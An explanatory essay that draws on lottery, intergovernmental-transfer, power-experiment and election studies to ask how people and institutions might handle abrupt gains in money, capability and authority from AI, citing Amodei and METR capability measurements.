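# What sudden windfalls reveal about how societies might handle abrupt gains in power from AI

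## Windfalls of money, revenue and capability

A windfall is a large, sudden gain that the recipient did not earn through comparable effort. A shop assistant might win several million dollars in a lottery, or a mayor might receive a larger national grant because the town has grown by a few dozen residents. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have spent decades studying what people and governments do when they suddenly have much more but their habits, skills and institutions have not changed. They often study lottery prizes, oil discoveries and government transfers. The question now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because AI may give some people, firms and states a larger gain than any of these.

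Much of the research concerns oil and minerals and uses terms from economics. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use, usually because of scarcity or control. If a company can find and pump a barrel of oil for $20, including a normal return to its investors, and sells it for $70, the other $50 is rent. Writers on corruption also use "political rents" to mean money that officials take for themselves from a public budget. The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse economically or politically because of those resources. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often funded by resource revenue, as Norway's is.

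Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) recount in *The Political Resource Curse* that economists long had only one reason to think windfall revenue could do harm: "Dutch disease", in which resource income drives up the real exchange rate and makes a country's other exports more expensive abroad. Later researchers added the political reasons that interest groups may fight over the money, in the worst case through civil war, and that officials may behave worse when they have more of it to spend.

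### Three kinds of gain

Private wealth goes to a person or household that can spend it more or less freely. A lottery prize is the standard example.

Officials spend public revenue on behalf of other people. Brazil's federal government bases its transfers to municipalities on population brackets, so a town that grows into a higher bracket receives more money without raising taxes.

A capability gain is an increase in what a person, firm or state can do, as distinct from an increase in its money. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, gives an example. The United States government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, but until now nobody could have sorted through so much speech. Amodei argues that with AI, the government could transcribe and interpret all of it and work out the attitudes and loyalties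 of most citizens. The government would gain this capability even if its budget stayed the same. Gaining authority over others is similar, since a newly promoted officer can give orders that colleagues could have ignored the day before.

These gains overlap in practice, since money buys capability, which can earn more money. They still need separate evidence because misuse of each harms different people and is not equally easy to correct. A lottery winner who wastes a prize mostly hurts one household. A mayor who wastes a grant hurts the residents, who can vote for someone else. A government that gains the power to watch its critics may also gain the power to silence people who would have corrected it. How lottery winners spend is therefore weak evidence about how an official would use unchecked authority.

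### How cases differ

The size of a windfall matters mainly in relation to the recipient's existing resources. A million dollars that would change a household's life is negligible in a national budget. For this reason, Brollo and colleagues express their results per 10% increase in a town's transfers rather than per million reais.

Speed matters because an institution can use only so much extra money or capability well in a given time, a limit known as its absorptive capacity. If a ministry has only enough engineers and inspectors to build ten sound schools a year, a tenfold increase in its budget will not let it build a hundred sound ones.

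Windfalls also differ in how long they last. A lottery prize may come only once, an oil field runs down, and the price of oil can halve while the field is still full. A recipient who mistakes a temporary gain for a lasting one takes on commitments that last longer than the money. Using a capability, unlike spending money, does not deplete it, but a rival who catches up can wipe out the advantage it gave.

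Who receives the gain also matters. A billion dollars can pay for an army if one ruler controls it, but gives nobody much power over anybody else if it is spread over a million bank accounts. Discretion, the range of choices a power-holder can make without anyone else's consent, is a useful concept for describing this difference.

Discretion depends in turn on whether other people can check how the recipient uses the gain. Voters can only partly check the use of public money because they cannot fully see what officials do. This lets officials serve themselves, which political economists call the political agency problem. In the model that Brollo and colleagues use, voters see the public services they get but never how much the mayor has kept, and an audit catches a dishonest mayor only some of the time.

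A capability gain can weaken the checks on power. Amodei points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Automated weapons and surveillance would have no such limits. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

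### How researchers isolate the effect of a windfall

Comparing people who have more money with people who have less can't show what the money caused. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains that people with higher incomes live longer, but this may be because the traits that help someone earn well also help them live long. The same problem arises with public money. If towns that receive large transfers have more corruption, the money may have caused it, but corrupt politicians may also be better at extracting transfers from the capital, or poor areas may both elect weaker politicians and qualify for more help.

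A lottery removes most of this doubt. People who buy more tickets win more often, but among those who bought the same number in the same draw, chance alone decides who wins. Before the draw, winners and losers are on average equally healthy, thrifty and ambitious, so if the groups are large and they differ five years later, the prize is the likely cause. Winners have to be compared with other players, because people who never play may differ from them in many ways. Even a perfect lottery study therefore measures the effects of winning only on people who play lotteries.

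Governments rarely distribute money by lottery, but their rules often come close to doing so. In Brazil, federal transfers to towns jump at fixed population thresholds. Towns just below and just above a threshold should be alike in nearly everything except the size of the grant, so researchers can treat a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold as the effect of the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if towns cannot choose their side of the threshold. If mayors could inflate the population count, towns on either side could differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

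In Brazil the cutoff was also slightly inexact, because some towns received an amount that did not match their population. Brollo and colleagues therefore used the thresholds as what economists call an instrument. They estimated how much more money towns received just above a threshold, then divided the difference in outcomes by that amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that towns just above a threshold get 8% more money on average and that auditors find serious violations in 4 percentage points more of them. Each extra 1% of transfers is then associated with a half-point increase in the share of towns with serious violations. The data on violations come from audits of municipal budgets that the central government picked at random.

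Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 economics prize with David Card, showed that such an estimate holds only for those whose treatment the rule changed. Angrist's study of schooling with Alan Krueger is an example. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each additional year of education, but part of that difference may arise because clever or ambitious people both study longer and earn more. To isolate the effect of schooling, Angrist and Krueger used the fact that pupils born early in the year, which is a matter of luck, could leave school after less time in class. Their estimate was 9%. As the Nobel Prize account stresses, that figure applies to people who left school when the law let them, not to those who were going to university anyway. Similarly, a Brazilian threshold is informative about towns near the threshold and grants of roughly that size.

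Neither method covers the largest cases. Countries do not receive oil fields at random, let alone a new general-purpose technology, so researchers who study whole countries have to rely on comparisons that leave more room for doubt.

### AI as a windfall

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the comparison plainly in an essay, writing that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether society's institutions are mature enough to wield it. The essay's title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence.

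In his essay, Amodei considers an AI system that is more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would react if 50 million such geniuses appeared in one country around 2027.

Anthropic and its competitors have put years of work and a great deal of money into their models, so their gain in power from AI is partly a return on effort. The gain looks much more like a windfall for a government that buys access to a finished model or seizes one.

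Amodei's essay discusses all three kinds of gain. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or some $600 billion today, and that the richest person alive in January 2026 already had more. If AI companies and their suppliers came to earn $3 trillion a year, personal fortunes could run well into the trillions. Amodei wants progressive taxes to turn part of this wealth into public revenue. His longest warnings are about power gained through autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He also fears that citizens will lose their influence over government once the economy no longer needs their work, a worry close to what Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the intelligence curse.

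Amodei sells the technology he warns about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observes that the warnings suit Anthropic's position as the safety-minded firm in its market, but does not call them insincere. Kahn also checked one of Amodei's earlier forecasts, and the result shows that a capability can exist well before most organisations have absorbed it. In early 2025 Amodei had said that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%.

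The best-known measure of how fast AI capability is growing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the horizon was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by a little over three each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.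 Before that update, METR's plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, a rate that multiplies it by eight in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the new version showed some capabilities still growing exponentially.

A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, and a model may finish such a task much faster than a person would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are based on skilled people who are new to the project, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The estimated rate of growth seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the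 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress carries over less well to work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. AI capability is therefore growing very fast but unevenly, and fastest on tasks where a computer can mark the answer.

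AI research is one place where the windfall has arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

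AI at the far end of this path is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The definition sets a higher bar than it may seem to. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

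Karnofsky listed three ways in which AI might qualify as transformative. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world. It could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to cause such a transition by itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which machines must perform every economically valuable task better than humans. That test suits a study of wages and taxes, but unlike Karnofsky's definition, it excludes a state whose new weapons or surveillance transform its power over its people while most of them still have jobs.

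## What lottery winners do with sudden wealth

The National Endowment for Financial Education (NEFE), an American nonprofit that promotes financial literacy, has disowned the claim that 70% of lottery winners go bankrupt within a few years. News stories about jackpots often repeat the figure, and many credit it to NEFE. In a 2018 statement, *Research Statistic on Financial Windfalls and Bankruptcy*, NEFE said that none of its research supports the figure and that it cannot confirm it. A participant probably mentioned it at a 2001 NEFE meeting of psychologists, financial planners and other experts, and news organisations later repeated it without checking with NEFE.

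Fortune has also reported that about a third of lottery winners go bankrupt, attributing the figure to the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards in one article (2016) and to a study of winners in another (2022). Researchers who matched Florida winners to court records found that about one in eighteen went bankrupt within five years.

### How often winners go bankrupt

Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2008), in *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, collected the names of people who won between $600 and $150,000 in Florida's Fantasy 5 game from 1993 to 2002, then searched for those names, county by county, in bankruptcy records. Of 34,987 first-time winners, 1,934 (5.5%) filed for bankruptcy within five years. The players went bankrupt at a rate of just under 1% a year, about twice the rate for all adults in the state. The prizes can't explain the higher rate, because people who won only $1,000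 or $2,000 filed at least as often as people who won $100,000.

To isolate the effect of the money, the researchers compared 1,212 people who had won $50,000 or more with nearly 14,700 who had won less than $10,000. Players could not control how many others picked the winning numbers and shared the pot, so the size of a prize was largely luck. After adjusting for the year of the win, the researchers also found that the two groups had gone bankrupt at similar rates before winning.

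In the first two years after the win, 1.0% of the large winners filed for bankruptcy, against 3.1% of the small winners. In years three to five, 4.3% of the large winners filed, against 2.9% of the small winners. After adjusting for the year and for a change in the game's prizes in 2001, the researchers estimated that a large prize cut the bankruptcy rate by 1.6 percentage points in the first period and raised it by 1.2 points in the second. They concluded that the money postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it, and reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2011.

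Most of the large winners had enough money to avoid bankruptcy. Their median prize was $65,000, whereas players who had gone bankrupt in the year before their win owed about $52,000 in unsecured debt, such as credit card balances. Yet among people who filed for bankruptcy in the five years after a win, those who had won $25,000 or more owed $57,000 on average, compared with $63,000 for those who had won less than $5,000. Florida lets bankrupt residents keep their homes, so winners could have protected the prize by putting it into a house before filing. In that case the larger winners should have had far more assets, but the difference in net assets was only about $10,000, which could be chance. Hankins and colleagues infer that the winners spent the money. They suggest that people may treat a prize as "found money" that need not go towards old debts, get used to luxuries they cannot afford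 to keep up, or intend to invest but give in to impatience.

The figures on debt come only from winners who went bankrupt, so they probably leave out people who cleared their debts with the prize. About 95% of the large winners did not file for bankruptcy in those five years. The later rise in bankruptcies is also less certain than the early fall. It is based on 52 people, and it shrank by about 40% and lost statistical significance when the researchers dropped winners who seemed to have played the same numbers more than once. Over the full five years, the best estimate is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of about 1. The Florida records therefore suggest that $50,000 or $100,000 often fails to rescue people who are already in financial trouble, but not that such prizes ruin people who were managing before.

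### Whether winners become happier

If winners commonly squandered their money, they should be no more satisfied with their finances years later than people who had won little or nothing. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) tested this in Sweden. In 2016 the national statistics agency surveyed people who had played in three lotteries between 5 and 22 years earlier, and 3,362 of them (69%) responded. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer with their prize in mind. The researchers sorted players into groups within which chance alone had set the size of the prize. They also published their plan of analysis before they saw any answers, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

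For every $100,000 won after tax, winners' satisfaction with life as a whole rose by 0.037 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Their satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067. These gains lasted but were small. At that rate, a $500,000 prize would raise a winner's life satisfaction by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Financial security seems to affect how people judge their lives as a whole more than it affects their day-to-day mood.

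Winning seems to have raised life satisfaction mainly by making people more satisfied with their finances. When the researchers held financial satisfaction constant, the effect on life satisfaction fell by 73%. They found no clear effect on how people felt about their health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood. The gain in life satisfaction did not fade. It was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000 among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, although early and late winners may differ in other ways.

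The older view was that people get used to a fortune and end up about as happy as before. Its best-known source is Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), which compared 22 major winners in Illinois with 22 controls from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The psychologists expected that ordinary pleasures would seem dull compared with the thrill of winning, and that winners would get used to the new pleasures money buys. The winners were indeed no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events.

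The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the 1978 result to their own scale and got a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost exactly the Swedish figure. A study with 22 people in each group will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more often than it detects it, so the Illinois result could not show that winning had no effect. The controls also came from the phone book rather than from losing players. Some later British and Swedish studies reported much larger gains, but they too were small or imprecise. Even if the true effect on mental health were at the top of the range that the 2016 survey allows, those studies would have had a 5% to 7% chance of detecting it. When a study with so little chance of detecting an effect does find one, it typically exaggerates it at least fivefold.

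### Work, saving and spending

Most winners keep working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that 85% to 89% did so across several studies of American and Swedish winners, even though average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one American study. Many use the money to work more flexibly. Some Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others shortened their hours. Older winners were more likely to retire.

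Winners do earn less, though, and in the United States the drop is considerable. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) links state lottery winnings from 1999 to 2016 to the tax records of American workers. It compares each winner's earnings before and after the win, using people who won in later years as a control group. For every extra $100 of wealth, a household earned about $2.30 less each year. The drop was $3.10 for households in the top quarter of incomes and $1.30 for those in the bottom quarter.

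To compare a lottery prize with yearly income, economists calculate how much of the prize a household has available each year. Each extra dollar of this unearned income reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. The lower earnings reduced the household's taxes by about 10 cents, leaving 60 cents for extra consumption. Some winners also accepted lower pay for an easier job. With an extra $10,000 a year, workers became about 10% more likely to move to an employer with lower average wages and 9% less likely to move to one with higher average wages.

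Swedish winners seem to have cut back on work far less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared winners of large and small prizes, or winners and non-winners with the same number of tickets, across about 247,000 observations. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell at once by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years, mostly because they worked shorter hours. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, cut yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. In the paper's model of a whole working life, someone who won at 20 gave up 17 cents of take-home pay for each dollar won, and someone who won at 60 gave up 4 cents.

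Much of the contrast with the American figure comes from measurement. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both countries' results on matching definitions, using a Swede who wins at 30:

| Fall in yearly earnings per extra dollar of yearly unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's own earnings before tax | 43 cents | 27 cents |
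| Winner's own earnings before tax, lower interest rate | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's own earnings after tax | 41 cents | 14 cents |

The often-quoted Swedish figure of 14 cents covers only the winner's take-home pay. Sweden taxes income heavily, so a worker who gives up a dollar of wages loses much less than a dollar of take-home pay. On the broadest measure, the Swedish response is 33 cents, still about 40% smaller than the American one.

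Differences in method, taxes, benefits and working conditions could explain the rest of the gap. The Swedish researchers could compare people in the same draw, whereas the American study had to rely on the timing of wins because American tax records do not show who bought how many tickets. If Swedish workers already have shorter hours and longer holidays, they may have less reason to spend a prize on free time, but that is a conjecture. Players' incomes probably do not explain the gap, because American lottery winners tend to be poorer than other Americans, and poorer American households cut their earnings less, which should make the American figure smaller.

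An earlier American study also found that windfalls barely affect work, but that result depended largely on its methods. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s and estimated that winners cut their earnings by 11 cents per dollar. They measured prizes before tax, counted only the winner's wages and assumed an interest rate of 10%. When Golosov and colleagues made the same choices with their own data, their estimate fell from 52 cents to 13.

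Golosov and colleagues found that American lottery winners keep most of a windfall for later years. Swedish winners also spend their prizes slowly, as Lindqvist and colleagues report from earlier work on the same Swedish lotteries, and put a substantial share into financial assets, often low-risk bonds. Winners in the Massachusetts survey had saved only 16 cents of every dollar about ten years on, according to Fortune, but the major prizes in that survey came in yearly instalments over 20 years, and someone who expects another cheque next year has less need to save this one. If poor self-control were the main danger, winners who received monthly instalments should have done better than those who received a lump sum, and the Swedish data show no such pattern.

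The contrast with the bankrupt winners in Florida probably reflects differences in who won and how much. In the United States, the effects of winning may be less lasting when the prize is small or the winner has a low income or little education, according to research reviewed in a 2025 study of lottery wealth and crime. An average across all winners can also hide a minority who were deep in debt before they won and soon fall back into it.

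Wealth also changes some habits much less than economists would expect. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2020) found that a $150,000 windfall made Swedes who had owned no shares only 12 percentage points more likely to own some. Standard models predict a far larger change, because a household with more to invest gains more from holding shares. The researchers conclude that unusual beliefs or preferences about shares keep many people out of the market.

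Family life and housing also change modestly. In the American tax data, each extra $100,000 won made single winners 0.8 percentage points more likely to marry and married winners 0.7 points less likely to divorce, which does not fit the popular belief that jackpots break up families. The Swedish estimates lean slightly towards more divorce but are too imprecise to contradict the American result. American winners were about 25% more likely to move house just after the win, mostly within the same state. They generally did not choose neighbourhoods with better schooling and income prospects for children, even when they had young children.

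### Whether sudden wealth changes criminal behaviour

In the United States, men in the poorest tenth of the population by income are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence within a five-year period. In Sweden they are 20 times as likely. Lottery prizes should reduce crime if lack of money causes much of this difference, but increase it if sudden wealth makes people reckless or contemptuous of the law.

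Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* that lottery prizes had no significant effect on criminal convictions in Sweden. They matched lottery players to the national register of convictions and compared players whose prizes differed only by chance. They estimated that a $100,000 prize raised the share of players convicted in the next seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from a base of 3.8%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The data rule out a reduction of more than 0.11 points.

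For the United States, the researchers compared about 1.17 million people who won between 2011 and 2014 with about 875,000 who won eight years later. They measured the gap in imprisonment between large and small winners, then subtracted the corresponding gap among the later winners, who had not yet won. They estimated that $100,000 in winnings increased imprisonment by 0.04 percentage points from a base of about 1.2%, again not a statistically significant effect. The data rule out a reduction of more than 0.07 points.

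Better lawyers do not seem to explain the Swedish result, since prizes also had no significant effect on whether the police suspected someone of a crime. Nor was there a significant effect on crimes for economic gain, violence, drugs, traffic offences or other crimes when the researchers examined each category separately. They found no clear benefit even among the tenth of Swedish players with the highest predicted risk of offending, 62% of whom already had a criminal record. Winners' children were no less likely to offend than other players' children, although the Swedish estimate for children is too imprecise to exclude a moderate benefit.

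Some earlier programmes that gave money to former prisoners or other vulnerable groups did reduce crime. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues point out that several also attached conditions, such as staying out of trouble, or encouraged recipients to work or take up training. Those incentives may have mattered more than the money.

The study is stronger evidence against a large reduction in crime than against a small increase. Its margins of error are wide enough that a $100,000 prize could raise Swedish convictions by about 0.5 points and American imprisonment by about 0.16 points, each more than a tenth of the base rate. When the researchers left out Swedish prizes above $595,000, the increase in convictions became barely statistically significant, but this was one of many checks. Convictions also miss misconduct that is legal or unreported, such as bullying an employee. The study does make it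 unlikely that a few hundred thousand dollars turns many law-abiding people into criminals.

### What limits the lesson

Most lottery prizes are modest. In the American crime data, 96% of winners received less than $10,000 and only 560 people received more than $1 million. In Sweden, 20 of about 354,000 players won that much. But the rare large prizes supply most of the information. In the Swedish survey of well-being, 415 prizes above $200,000 accounted for 91% of the variation that the researchers could use. The studies are therefore reasonably informative about gains of a few hundred thousand dollars, but they cannot show how people handle billions, let alone the personal fortunes in the trillions that Amodei thinks AI could produce.

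People also choose to play the lottery, but this is less of a problem than it might seem when generalizing to ordinary households. Vanderbilt University's (2009) account of the Florida research cites an earlier finding that more than half of American adults had played in the past year, and Swedish players resemble other Swedes in most respects. American winners are less typical. About 44% have been to college, against 53% of comparable Americans, and they are more likely to have been in prison. Generalizing to people who gain power is harder, because a lottery picks winners without regard to ambition, while the heads of governments and AI companies have usually competed for their positions for years.

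A lottery prize also raises the winner's income while everyone else's stays the same, so wages, rents and prices do not move and the effect of the money is easier to isolate. If AI raised everyone's income at once, landlords could charge more and employers might have to offer higher wages to keep staff. Alaska's oil dividend, which goes to nearly every resident each year, is a closer test of that case.

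The most important limit of the lottery comparison is that a prize gives winners no authority over other people and no power to change the laws, courts and banks around them. These institutions stay the same after the win and do much to keep winners' mistakes small. A bank holds the money safely, bankruptcy law limits what creditors can take from a winner who overspends, and a winner who drives drunk faces the same police and judges as anyone else. Psychologists have had to study authority over other people separately, in experiments.

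## What sudden authority over others does to people

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is hard to test by watching powerful people, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Many psychologists have instead asked volunteers to remember or imagine having power, but volunteers can often guess the purpose of such an experiment. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly gave some people real control over other people's pay, and from elections so close that luck largely decided who won.

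### Control over other people's pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) divided power into the number of people a leader controls and the leader's discretion, which they measured as the number of options open to the leader.

Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school. The researchers picked 162 of them at random as leaders and made the rest followers, who had no say. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay while the followers sat in the same room. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either three options or four:

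| Leader's choice | Leader's points | Points for a single follower | Points for each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Self-serving | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very self-serving (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. Compared with the default, under both self-serving choices the followers together lost six points for every five the leader gained, so the group as a whole ended up poorer.

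With one follower and three options, leaders had an estimated 39% chance of making a self-serving choice. Adding two followers alone raised it to 61%, and adding a fourth option alone raised it to 59%. Leaders with both the extra followers and the extra option made self-serving choices 78% of the time.

The experiment does not fully separate power from temptation. The fourth option raised a leader's maximum gain from 50 points to 150, and someone who would not take money from a stranger to gain $2.80 might do so to gain $8.40. When a leader had three followers, a self-serving choice also harmed each one less, by 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing from taxpayers, where each victim loses little.

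They explain their results with a simple model, in which a leader who takes an amount *x* has a utility of

*L* + *lx* − *θ*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, *n* is the most that social norms allow, and *θ*(*p*) is the psychological discomfort of taking each unit beyond the norm. Breaking the norm is worthwhile when *l* is greater than *θ*(*p*). The researchers assume that this discomfort falls as power, *p*, rises, but they did not measure how leaders felt. Leaders might have behaved the same way if power had not changed them and they were only responding to larger gains and smaller harms.

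### Whether honest people resist

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% picked the default, 16% the generous option and 3% the self-serving one. The researchers then told everyone the result.

The 168 leaders in the analysis then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options, and 96 kept that arrangement throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and an additional option in the third, which was very self-serving.

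Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of acting selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, and then to 39% when they got the extra option. Among leaders who didn't, it stayed between 13% and 15%. The first increase was borderline significant and the second was clearly significant. Discretion seems to have mattered more than the number of followers, although the extra option always came last and again tripled the possible gain.

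Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not make the self-serving choice. In the last two stages, 47% of those with little power never made that choice, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. Part of this gap existed from the start, because the leaders who later gained power happened to be somewhat more selfish in the first stage. The increase in self-serving choices from stage to stage is therefore better evidence of power's effect than the gap is.

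Several weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer self-serving choices at first, but gaining power increased their selfishness about as much as it did other leaders'. With only 168 leaders, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty. Selfishness grew most among powerful leaders with high testosterone, as the researchers had predicted. But their model included many other traits, so this result needs confirmation in a larger sample.

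### A second team's results

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the one-decision game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. As in the Swiss study, more discretion increased selfish behaviour, but this time having more followers made no clear difference. With three options, 24% of leaders with one follower and 26% of leaders with three followers made a self-serving choice. With four options, the figures were 53% and 47%.

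Most of the increase came from leaders who took the new, most profitable option. About 22% of leaders with four options chose it, while the share choosing the milder self-serving option hardly changed, at 29% compared with 25% among leaders with three options. The simpler explanation is that leaders took more because more was available, not that discretion made them more selfish in general. If it had, the milder option should have become more popular too, unless the leaders who would have switched to it chose the most profitable one instead.

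Even the effect of discretion is fragile. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders from sessions so small that participants might have worked out who was who. When these leaders were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify the people they would hurt. That would fit the idea that anonymity makes abuse easier, but a solid effect should not depend on so few people.

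Having more followers did seem to change how leaders thought. After learning their role but before dividing the money, they answered questions about moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a measure that averaged 39 out of 100. There was only suggestive evidence that this shift made them act more selfishly. Answering the questions may also have made leaders more scrupulous, which could help explain why they were less selfish than the Swiss leaders.

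Other experiments suggest that the effect of power depends on who receives it. In a 2012 study by DeCelles and colleagues, cited by Bendahan and colleagues, power made people more self-interested if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh in which power strengthened concern for others among people who already tended to have it. They also cite a 2015 study by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky in which power increased lying that benefited the liar but reduced lying that benefited someone else.

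These findings don't fit easily with the Swiss result that honesty offered no protection. A strong moral identity may protect people in a way that general honesty does not, or the Swiss sample may have been too small to detect any protection from honesty. Some psychologists report that leaders do less harm when they think of power as a responsibility, but Giurge and colleagues warn that participants in those experiments may have guessed how they were supposed to behave.

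### What election winners gain

The leaders in these games were mostly students of about 21. They earned between $12 and $21 in the first Swiss experiment and about $59 on average in the second. Nobody could catch them, dismiss them or vote them out. Politicians hold real authority for years and have far more to gain and lose.

Candidates who barely win an election should closely resemble those who barely lose, so researchers can compare the two groups much as they compare Brazilian towns on either side of a population threshold.

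*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) studied the wealth of state politicians in India, where candidates have had to declare their assets since 2003. It compared winners with runners-up who ran again at the next election, because a second declaration showed how each person's wealth had changed. Winners' assets grew 3% to 5% a year faster than runners-up's, and the difference was similar in close races. Official salaries were too low to explain it.

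The gains were largest where politicians had more power or weaker oversight. In close races in four states known for corruption, winners' assets grew about 10% a year faster than those of runners-up. There was no detectable difference in other states. First-time winners did no better than the candidates they had beaten. Ministers' assets grew about 6% a year faster than those of former ministers, most of whom had lost the post because their party lost power. Yet ministers were paid only slightly more than ordinary legislators and faced stricter limits on outside work.

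Two elections in the state of Bihar in 2005 came even closer to an experiment. No party could form a government after the February vote, so the state voted again that autumn, and in some seats the winner and runner-up changed places. The assets of 25 candidates who lost the first vote but won the second grew by an average of 29% a year, compared with 16% for 26 candidates who won the first but lost the second. However, in the 11 seats where both candidates ran again in 2010, the gap was only about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

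All these figures depend on what politicians chose to declare, and a minister who takes bribes has good reason not to declare them. The average may also hide large differences between politicians. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, Bhavnani estimated that holding office increased winners' assets by 4% to 6% a year, but that only 4% to 9% of winners had gains too large to explain by legitimate means. Bhavnani calls the results "arguably modest and statistically fragile".

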